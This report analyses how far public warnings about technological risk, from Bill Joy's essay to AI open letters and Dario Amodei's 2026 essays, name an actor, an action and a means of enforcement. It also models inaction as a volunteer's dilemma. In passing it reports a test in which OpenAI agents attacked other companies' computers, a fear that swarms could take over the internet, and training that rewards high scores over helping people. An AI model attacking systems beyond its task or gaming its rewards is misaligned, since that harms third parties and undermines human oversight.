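# Who is held responsible when technologists warn of risks without offering remedies

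## Warnings, remedies and kinds of responsibility

People who build a technology are often the first to see what could go wrong with it, and some warn the public. Physicists did so with the atomic bomb, biologists did so with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and researchers and executives at AI companies are doing so now. Many of these warnings describe a danger without settling who should act, what they should do, or who would make them do it. As a result, sometimes nobody takes on the job of preventing the harm.

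Bill Joy, for example, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and had helped design several of its microprocessors. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics carry a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because their products can copy themselves and one engineered organism or machine can become many. Building a nuclear weapon also took rare materials and secret information, while Joy expected that small groups or even individuals could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone.

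He considered defensive shields and escape into space, and dismissed both. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 on biological and chemical weapons. He thought relinquishment would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", and that scientists and engineers would need a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and the courage to blow the whistle.

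Joy did not say who would run the inspections, who would decide which knowledge was too dangerous, or what would happen to a company that carried on regardless. The last omission is a large one because, as he pointed out, corporations were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed the bomb. In a footnote he quoted David Forrest's argument that legal liability would not be enough, because no developer could bear the cost of a destroyed biosphere. That left only government regulation, which Joy called "not a comforting thought". His own next steps were to raise the matter at the Aspen Institute and to propose that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences study it. Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, a press account from the time, took him to be raising the possibility of voluntary relinquishment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published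 that May, called the idea unrealistic.

### How much of a remedy a warning contains

Here, a warning is a public statement, by people with inside knowledge of a technology, that it may cause serious harm. A remedy is a proposal for who should do what about the harm and how that action would be enforced. The addressee is whoever the warner asks to act, explicitly or implicitly. Joy mostly addressed "we", meaning the human species, though he also made a specific request of scientists and engineers.

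Warnings differ in how much of a remedy they offer, and four levels are enough to sort most of them. The examples below come from AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a comparison of five episodes, published in late 2023.

| Step | What the warner supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harm | Alan Turing's remark in 1951 that intelligent machines would at some stage take control |
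| 2 | A harm and an actor | A 2007 draft principle that an international body should decide whether to send messages to extraterrestrials |
| 3 | A harm, an actor and an action | The 1974 request that biologists suspend certain recombinant DNA experiments |
| 4 | All of these, with enforcement | The safety guidelines that followed, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding |

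Joy belongs on step three because he named an action and some of the people who should take it. His remarks on inspection lean towards enforcement, but he didn't name an enforcer. The two recombinant DNA entries show that other people can also move a warning up the scale later.

A higher step does not make a warning truer or a proposal wiser. Someone can attach a precise, enforceable demand to a danger that does not exist, and a bare warning may be enough where an agency already has a duty to act on it. Stopping at step one is also defensible, because finding a fault in a machine and drafting a law are different skills. Joy, who admitted that he came to the subject as a generalist, asked whether that should diminish his concerns. But he had little patience with colleagues who behaved "as if awareness of what could happen is response enough".

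### Duties before a harm and blame after it

Responsibility can mean a duty to prevent a harm (forward-looking responsibility) or blame or legal liability for a harm that has happened (backward-looking responsibility). After a train crash, people who ask who is responsible usually want to know whose fault it was. Before any crash, the same question is about whose job it is to keep the trains safe.

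An actor can have forward-looking responsibility for an outcome without being to blame when things go wrong. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, give the example of the director of a public transport company, who has a duty to ensure that passengers travel safely. She must hire qualified drivers, have them instructed, buy safe vehicles and keep up the inspections. If she does all this and a storm or a terrorist attack still injures passengers, nobody can fairly blame her, because she fully met her responsibility.

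Blame can also fall on an actor who had little of the original duty to prevent harm. *The Food Warden* (Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel, 2017) reports a workshop in which eleven people from government, industry and research discussed an imagined bacterial sensor in meat packaging that shows when the meat has gone off. The participants gave the largest share of the duty to prevent problems to the researchers and developers. The organisers then described a party at which all the children fell ill after eating hamburgers from a snack bar, where some of the sensor pockets had torn open. Most participants blamed the snack bar, even though nine of the eleven thought the developers should have foreseen such an event. Robaey and colleagues suggest that people look for root causes when they plan ahead and for the nearest cause once something has gone wrong. The workshop is weak evidence because it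 had only eleven participants, and none of the invited civil society groups came. But if the pattern is common, developers receive less blame for a failure than their power to prevent it would suggest.

A duty must also be one that somebody can perform. Van de Poel and Sand hold that forward-looking responsibility should be assigned only to an actor who knows at least one feasible way to bring about the desired result and can, in normal circumstances, supervise it and step in. When a warning is on step one, where the harm is clear but nobody has described a way to prevent it, there may be no actor who can fairly be given the duty.

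People can, however, take on a duty before they have the means to fulfil it. In another of the authors' examples, a resident worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install lights or speed bumps, so she organises her neighbours or stands for the city council. Such commitments are usually optional, but the authors think they can become obligatory, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has or could acquire unique abilities to deal with it, and how closely the person is connected with it. The last two factors seem to apply strongly to someone who has built a dangerous technology and understands it better than anyone else.

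The usual explanation for warnings without remedies is that builders lack the power to impose them. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares today's AI engineers with the Manhattan Project scientists, who saw the need for limits on the bomb but had no authority to impose them. The comparison suits an engineer better than a chief executive, who can at least decide what the company builds next.

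### The actors

Six kinds of actor recur in arguments about AI. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Deployers are businesses and public bodies that build a model into a product or service, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The European Union's AI Act already gives these two groups different duties. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) explains that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to exercise it.

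Governments write and enforce such rules, which appears to change what companies do. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of how companies responded after AI systems had harmed people, found that large technology firms engaged with their role where a regulator had jurisdiction and applied pressure. Elsewhere they engaged superficially or not at all. Civil society means organisations outside government and the industry, such as unions, campaign groups, nonprofit evaluators and professional bodies. Users are the people who work with the systems or talk to them.

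Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, and with AI they face a long chain of contributors. In an example from *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), one company supplies training data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and then a user causes harm. Proving each party's share is difficult, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability law can handle such cases. Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. It differs from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each actor to do less because others could also act.

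Experts mostly agree on who should be responsible for AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, in which 272 specialists gave anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and could then revise their ratings. The study defined responsibility by an actor's obligation to lead, its capability and its causal influence on the harm. On a scale from one to five, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was four or five for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about the same. Users and members of the public were rated at most moderately responsible, though the experts judged them the most vulnerable. These ratings don't show how well developers or governments handle a risk once they are responsible for it, but past technologies offer some evidence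 on that.

### Learning from earlier technologies

To compare past cases, this report defines a working mitigation as a measure that someone carried out and that measurably reduced the harm or people's exposure to it. Hansen and Tickner describe a clear example in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a substance that blocks the reaction, and began monitoring their plants. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

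The US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976 fails the same test. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, so the campaign had no harm to reduce. A pledge, a published policy or a statute also fails until somebody acts on it. For harms that have not yet occurred, such as an AI takeover, only a change in exposure is measurable.

The comparison covers AI and six older cases. The older cases were chosen mainly because they differ in who ended up with the risk. They also differ in how close the warners were to the technology.

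| Case | Who warned | Maker or outsider | Who took on the risk, willingly or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Paul Berg and fellow biologists | Makers | The scientists themselves |
| Atomic weapons | Manhattan Project scientists | Makers | Governments |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland | Outside scientists | Governments |
| Penicillin | Alexander Fleming | Its discoverer | Doctors and patients |
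| Social media | Former employees and academic researchers | Both | Users and parents, later the courts |
| Year-2000 bug (software that stored years as two digits) | Programmers | Makers | Owners of the affected computers |

Molina and Rowland had no inside knowledge of the industry whose products they studied, so their warning does not strictly fit the definition above. The report includes it to show what changes when a warning comes from people who do not make or sell the product.

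Six cases are too few for statistics, and anyone who picks them already knows how they ended. Easy problems may also be more likely to attract owners. If a government takes charge of a hazard because it can remove it cheaply, its success looks like proof that governments are the right owners, when it succeeded because the problem was easy. Including cases in which the same kind of actor did well with one risk and badly with another gives some protection against this mistake. Atomic weapons and ozone are such a pair for governments.

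### What earlier comparisons found

The largest earlier effort is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001 with 14 case studies and 12 lessons. Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists the cases, which include asbestos, benzene, the ozone hole and antibiotics fed to farm animals. The agency asked its authors to limit hindsight by judging decisions by the "spirit of the times", as edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported. In all 14 cases, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite error, unnecessary precaution, and found none suitable. The year-2000 bug was among the candidates for later study. The collection can show how neglect happens, but because it includes only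 ignored warnings that proved right, it cannot show how often warnings are right.

The second volume, in 2013, added 20 case studies, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*. The European Environment Agency reported in the closing chapter that many of the lessons were similar to the earlier ones, and called for new political and financial institutions to counter short-term thinking. The volume also took up the missing question of false alarms. Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation, and checked each against reviews by international scientific panels, then national ones, then the journals. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases qualified: swine flu, the labelling of saccharin as a possible carcinogen, restrictions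 on food irradiation, and a feared return of a corn disease in 1971. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

PreventionWeb's summary of the volume cites the four cases out of 88 as evidence that precaution is "nearly always beneficial", but the count is too narrow to show that. It measures how many complaints about over-regulation held up and leaves out every alarm on which no regulator acted. It therefore excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, although large studies found no such link and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Two of the four cases concern natural diseases, so the count includes only two confirmed false alarms about a technology, saccharin and irradiation.

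AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, looked at a narrower set of five episodes in which scientists asked whether their own work might end the world. The episodes concerned recombinant DNA, messages to extraterrestrials, AI, and fears that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere or a particle collider would destroy the planet. In the three episodes where experts could not agree on the size of the risk, some of them asked for a moratorium, but only the biologists observed one.

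Most limits that scientists proposed for an acceptable risk of extinction were tiny. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly set the limit at about three in a million. Physicists writing for the European laboratory CERN called a bound of two in a hundred million safe for the collider. Another physicist, Adrian Kent, objected that even this implied 120 expected deaths over ten years. AI researchers in a survey cited by AI Impacts gave a median estimate of 5 to 10% for catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction.

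In all five episodes, the scientists tended to keep the discussion among themselves. The collider's risk assessments came out only a year before the machine started, after press reports had alarmed the public. The public did not learn of the fear about the atmosphere until many years after the first bomb test.

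## What AI warnings ask for, and of whom

AI warnings since 2023 have ranged in length from a single sentence to a 20,000-word essay, and their demands have varied as widely. One of the most demanding, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called in March 2023 for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

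That only just puts the letter on step four of the scale, because the signatories did not say which governments should act or under what law. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few early signatures came from the leading laboratories. Most of the people asking for a pause would therefore not have had to pause their own work.

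Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google that May, partly so that he could speak more freely about the risks. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (Brown) reports that he told a conference he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" but did not. He asked people to get together, think hard and see whether a solution existed. He thought that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries compete. Fortune (2023) reported that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". This is a step-one warning, although Hinton had looked for a remedy.

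At the end of the same month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement did not specify whose priority this should be or what anyone should do about it.

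### Why short statements leave out the actor

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, deliberately kept the statement short. He told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the particular risks or how to prevent them, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Some signatories already supported specific interventions. A week earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among the leading AI makers and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman had also supported government licences for makers of the largest models. If Hendrycks had included any of these proposals, he would probably have lost the signatories who disagreed with it.

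In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Hinton also signed, two years after calling a mere pause unrealistic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the earlier extinction statement was meant to establish a consensus about the risk, the earlier pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear timetable, and the new statement combined a broad coalition with a call for action.

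The October statement calls for a prohibition but doesn't say who should carry it out. Only states can prohibit things, so governments are the implied addressee. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, objected that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", the blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball thought a prohibition would work only with global coordination, and he feared the powerful global body this might create. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, told Hardin that it was not a ban in the usual sense, simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. Neither reading is plainly wrong, because the statement names no enforcer.

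In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, attributes the letter's reach to its wording. The drafters asked only for preparation, wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written of a pause, and did not specify how bad the danger might be. The letter's 1,224 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By one rough count, nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google.

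Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the signatories had compromised too much to attract so many names. He suspected that the public would take "emerging risks" to mean today's models breaking out of their test environments, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. If engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would fall, he argued, somebody would close the bridge immediately. thezvi agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it as necessary for a wide coalition. Neither man dwelt on the further problem that a company's failure to treat something as a global priority is harder to detect than a broken promise to stop.

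### From naming harms to drafting laws

Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023. In 2026 he published four essays, and he asked for more in each one. The first, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared in January. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, published the same day as the essay, Frazier (2026) evaluated its policy recommendations. The 22-word statement of 2023 had none to evaluate. Amodei first wanted a modest law that would require every frontier developer to be open about its safety practices. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as saying that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation".

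By June Amodei considered transparency insufficient. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed regulating AI much as aircraft are regulated. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei added that AI might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and threaten humanity as a whole. That could call for harsher rules, but he did not want to get ahead of events, so his detailed remedy addressed the lesser of the two dangers.

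In September he asked for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked the computers of other companies. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

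1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators access close to that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wanted governments to require the same of its competitors.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

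The proposal marked a change of mind about timing. Amodei thought that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI development from ever becoming fully self-improving, and would pace progress across the frontier. Anthropic voluntarily took some first steps, including delaying its next training run. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

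Some groups outside the companies also went from making forecasts to recommending action. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit known for a dire forecast in 2025, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That month, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives also issued a short statement on the economic consequences of AI. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the statement as a call for governments and businesses to prepare immediately for a change that could be bigger and faster than the Industrial Revolution. The call specifies who should act, but "prepare" is too vague for anyone to check whether they have done it.

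Other warnings from the same autumn contained much less. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a thread of seven posts on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He urged researchers still in the laboratories to "call for different conditions". In his sixth post, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026), he added that the solution may require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. In an interview with TIME, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said the leading companies should at least agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. He named actions but gave nobody the job of imposing the ban or policing the agreement.

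Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models on human feedback, gave a warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia reported that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, because training rewards models for high scores more than for helping people.

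| Warning | Harm | Addressee | Action | Enforcement | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, pause letter (Future of Life Institute) | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop training the largest models for six months | Government moratorium | 4 |
| May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton | Machines that take control | People in general | Look for a solution | None | 1 |
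| May 2023, extinction statement (Center for AI Safety) | Human extinction | None | None | None | 1 |
| October 2025, superintelligence statement | Loss of control, extinction | Governments (implied) | Prohibit superintelligence for now | None | 3 |
| January 2026, Amodei's first essay | Rogue AI, misuse | Legislators | Require transparency | Law | 4 |
| June 2026, Amodei | Four dangers, including loss of control | Government | Require tests, block unsafe models | Law | 4 |
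| July 2026, "We Must Act Now" | Economic upheaval | Governments, businesses | Prepare | None | 2 |
| July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier" | AI progress beyond human control | US government | Support work on tools for slowing down | None | 3 |
| September 2026, Jacob Coxon | Human extinction | Researchers, AI companies | Demand change, hold back self-improvement | None | 3 |
| September 2026, Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | None | None | None | 1 |
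| September 2026, Amodei | Uncontrolled swarms of agents | Anthropic, its competitors, governments | Admit evaluators, limit the pace | Law for the first step, open for the rest | 4 in part |
| November 2026, Amodei | Loss of control, misuse | Legislators | Adopt five principles | Law | 4 |
| November 2026, Paul Christiano's forecast | AI takeover | None | None | None | 1 |

One of the three warnings from 2023 reaches step three or higher, as do seven of the ten later ones. However, four of those seven are by Amodei, and without his essays the later count is three out of six. Length also matters, because an essay has room for a policy, while a post on X or a sentence for mass signature mostly does not. Company leaders also had proposals in 2023, when Altman, for example, supported licences. The clearer change is that leaders of frontier developers asked for oversight of their work in 2023,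 and by late 2026 some of them were asking for limits on its speed.

All eight warnings that name an action leave the measure that would bind the whole industry to someone other than the warner. Researchers appeal to their employers or the federal government, and a chief executive appeals to legislators. Amodei's essays are a partial exception because they also describe things that Anthropic does alone. This is not necessarily evasion, since no company can pass a law, and a law that Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic too. "Pacing the Frontier" argued that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing down by itself, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. But in September 2026 the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI in turn asked the laboratories to work together on pacing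 development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

### The dispute over motives

Some critics doubt that people in the industry who warn about AI want anyone to act. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology and turns them into fears. He was writing mainly about academics and journalists, but other critics have applied the idea to developers, arguing that warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is.

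The fear that insiders express in private is some evidence against the view that AI warnings are marketing, since an advertisement has to be public. Hendrycks told Roose in 2023 that many people in AI voiced their concerns only privately. Coxon similarly wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". Both men have issued warnings, so their testimony is not neutral. Hubinger's post is harder to explain as marketing, because few companies would advertise that they have no plan for making their future product safe.

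Before anyone accused him of it, Coxon denied that he was seeking publicity, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a post quoted by Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. He also gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company's expected stock market flotation, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. paddo adds that he had joined the company only in July and left before any of the shares vested, so the cost to him was money he expected to receive. Giving it up is a reason to think he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk. The newsletter Interconnects described Coxon as unaware of what was coming and attributed the spread of his thread to the fact that "fear sells", which explains little about why he wrote it.

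A second suspicion is that developers call for regulation to shape it to their own advantage. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped write the language of "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, or control over the rules meant to restrain it. If all developers slowed down together, the leading companies would keep their lead. Critics could cite Amodei's September essay, where he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

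His June proposal fits the suspicion less well. It would spare small competitors by applying only above a threshold of computing power, and it would let the government block Anthropic's own models. A company could still profit from such a system if its rivals found the tests harder to pass. Although outsiders cannot determine his motives from an essay, they can check whom each proposal would burden. The June proposal would burden Anthropic more than the January one.

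Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a different complaint, one that does not depend on anyone's motives. The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute letter cites their paper on the dangers of large language models. In a public reply that March, they objected that the letter directed attention to imagined digital minds and away from the companies building AI now, which they argued were already exploiting workers and taking other people's data. They held that the builders of a system, never the system itself, are responsible for it, and they wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They named an actor, an action and a means of enforcement, which puts these critics of the warning on step four.

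The complaint is strongest against the extinction statement, which lists AI alongside pandemics, which usually have no manufacturer. It is weaker against the pause letter, whose signatories addressed the companies and asked for audits and liability, and against the warnings of 2026, most of which concern particular developers and in some cases a particular incident.

### Whether a warner owes a remedy

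Two days after Coxon's resignation, a friend asked Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, what to do about the "impending AI apocalypse". She found no answer in Coxon's posts. He had not named a project to shut down, a law to pass or a leader who should resign, and he had published no emails or examples of negligence. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom she quotes, predicted that such general alarm would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini does not mention the temporary ban in Coxon's sixth post, but she was right that he gave the public nothing to do.

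Her criticism combines two demands. Emails showing that executives ignored a danger would help a court or regulator assign blame, which is backward-looking responsibility, but nobody could learn from them how to keep a superintelligence under control. Coxon told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded, largely from events that were already public, that AI was speeding up and was not under control, so he was not exposing a secret.

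Defenders of the superintelligence statement argued in 2025 that a warning has value before anyone has worked out a remedy. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that people first need to know that many others share their concern, and that specific plans can follow. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour", as thezvi reports. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Both points seem right. A demand can come before its details, but in this case the missing details include the hardest part of the problem. An inspector who walks into a factory can see children at work, whereas a laboratory's progress towards superintelligence may be invisible from outside.

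Other people may also be better than AI developers at designing remedies. Amodei admits that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see danger coming but not its exact form, and feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. Developers also have a financial stake in the rules. But van de Poel and Sand's criteria for when a person must take on a duty include unique abilities and a close connection to the problem, and both suggest that the duty falls on the developers.

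It is sensible for builders to supply what only they know, such as what their systems can do, which safeguards have failed and what would be lost by slowing down. They can leave drafting laws to others. A chief executive owes more than a researcher because he can also change what his company does. By this standard, Coxon can be excused for not writing a bill. The more reasonable complaint is that he described so little of what he had seen inside the two companies.

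If people needed a remedy before they could warn of a risk, Hinton and Hubinger would both have had to keep quiet. The public would not know that the head of alignment science at a leading developer sees no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon told TIME that many colleagues shared his fears but stayed quiet because they thought the race would continue regardless. Forlini conceded that a thread with so little detail might make it easier for others to speak, and several did. Two more Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", according to paddo.

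Specific demands can also be used to discredit people who never made them. thezvi, who declined to sign the pause letter, came to believe that its opponents had used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. Vague demands let the people they concern agree and carry on as before. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", a day after publishing a plan that ruled out a halt. paddo concluded that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is too harsh, because Anthropic has since let outside evaluators in, but Amodei would have found it harder to agree if Coxon had asked Anthropic by name to stop.

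## Why a known risk can be left with no one

A warning addressed to no one in particular reaches many people who could act on it. They may all believe it and want the harm prevented, yet each may do nothing because someone else could deal with it. Game theory gives a first estimate of how often this should happen.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose a fallen tree blocks a road that several neighbours use, and one phone call to the council would get it cleared. Each neighbour would rather call than leave the road blocked, but would most like someone else to call. The sociologist Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled such situations as a game with n actors. Every actor gains b if at least one of them acts, and each one who acts loses c, which is less than b. A volunteer therefore ends up with b − c whatever the others do, while an actor who holds back gets b if someone else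 volunteers and nothing if nobody does.

The best outcome is for exactly one neighbour to call. Once everyone expects a particular neighbour to call, nobody has a reason to do otherwise, because she knows the road will stay blocked unless she calls, and the others know they don't need to. But nothing in the game determines which of the n neighbours that will be. If the neighbours are alike and cannot talk to each other, the only stable solution that treats them all the same is for each to call with the same probability. Game theorists call this the symmetric equilibrium.

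Let q be the chance that any one neighbour waits. A neighbour who waits gets b unless all n − 1 others wait too, so waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average, while calling is worth b − c. The two must be equal, because otherwise everyone would choose the better option, and then each would want to switch. So q^(n−1) = c/b, which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody calls is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

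| Number who could act | Chance that each holds back, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 99% | just under 50% | just under 10% |

Each extra neighbour is another possible caller but also gives the others more reason to wait. The second effect is larger, so the chance that nobody calls rises towards c/b as the group grows. It is zero only when there is a single neighbour who knows she is the only one, because she has nobody to wait for. Neighbours also gain nothing on average by waiting. In equilibrium each gets an average of b − c, exactly what she would have had by calling, because her losses when nobody calls cancel out what she saves when someone else does.

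*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that larger groups fail more often even when several people may offer and only one has to do the job. Fear of wasted effort therefore does not drive the result.

The model assumes that the actors are identical, care only about their own payoffs, know b and c, and choose once, at the same time, without talking. It also assumes that one volunteer is enough. Several of these assumptions fail for AI. Developers and governments often talk to each other, and one company's restraint does not remove a danger that its rivals keep creating. The cost of acting may also exceed the actor's own benefit. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive cost itself, while the benefit goes to society. If c is greater than b for a company, it will not volunteer even when it is the only one that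 could. Telling the company that it is responsible is then not enough, and somebody has to change what it gains or loses by acting.

Real actors also differ in strength, and the formula gives a strange result when they do. If three people on a lake shore see someone drowning and only one of them can swim, the equilibrium makes the swimmer the least likely to jump in, because she will leave the rescue to chance only if the others are very likely to jump. The economist Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points predicts the opposite, because it holds that people settle on the solution that stands out, which here is for the swimmer to jump in.

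In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) tested both predictions on 328 students in Mannheim, who could earn about ten marks. In some pairs, acting cost one player 10 points and the other 50, for a benefit of 100. Only 5% of the students with the lower cost held back, compared with 81% of those with the higher cost, as Schelling's theory suggests. When players had equal costs and benefits, with c/b at 0.5, 39% held back in pairs and 72% in groups of five, somewhat below the predicted 50% and 84%. If the players chose independently, those rates would leave about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five with no volunteer, a much smaller rise than the formula predicts.

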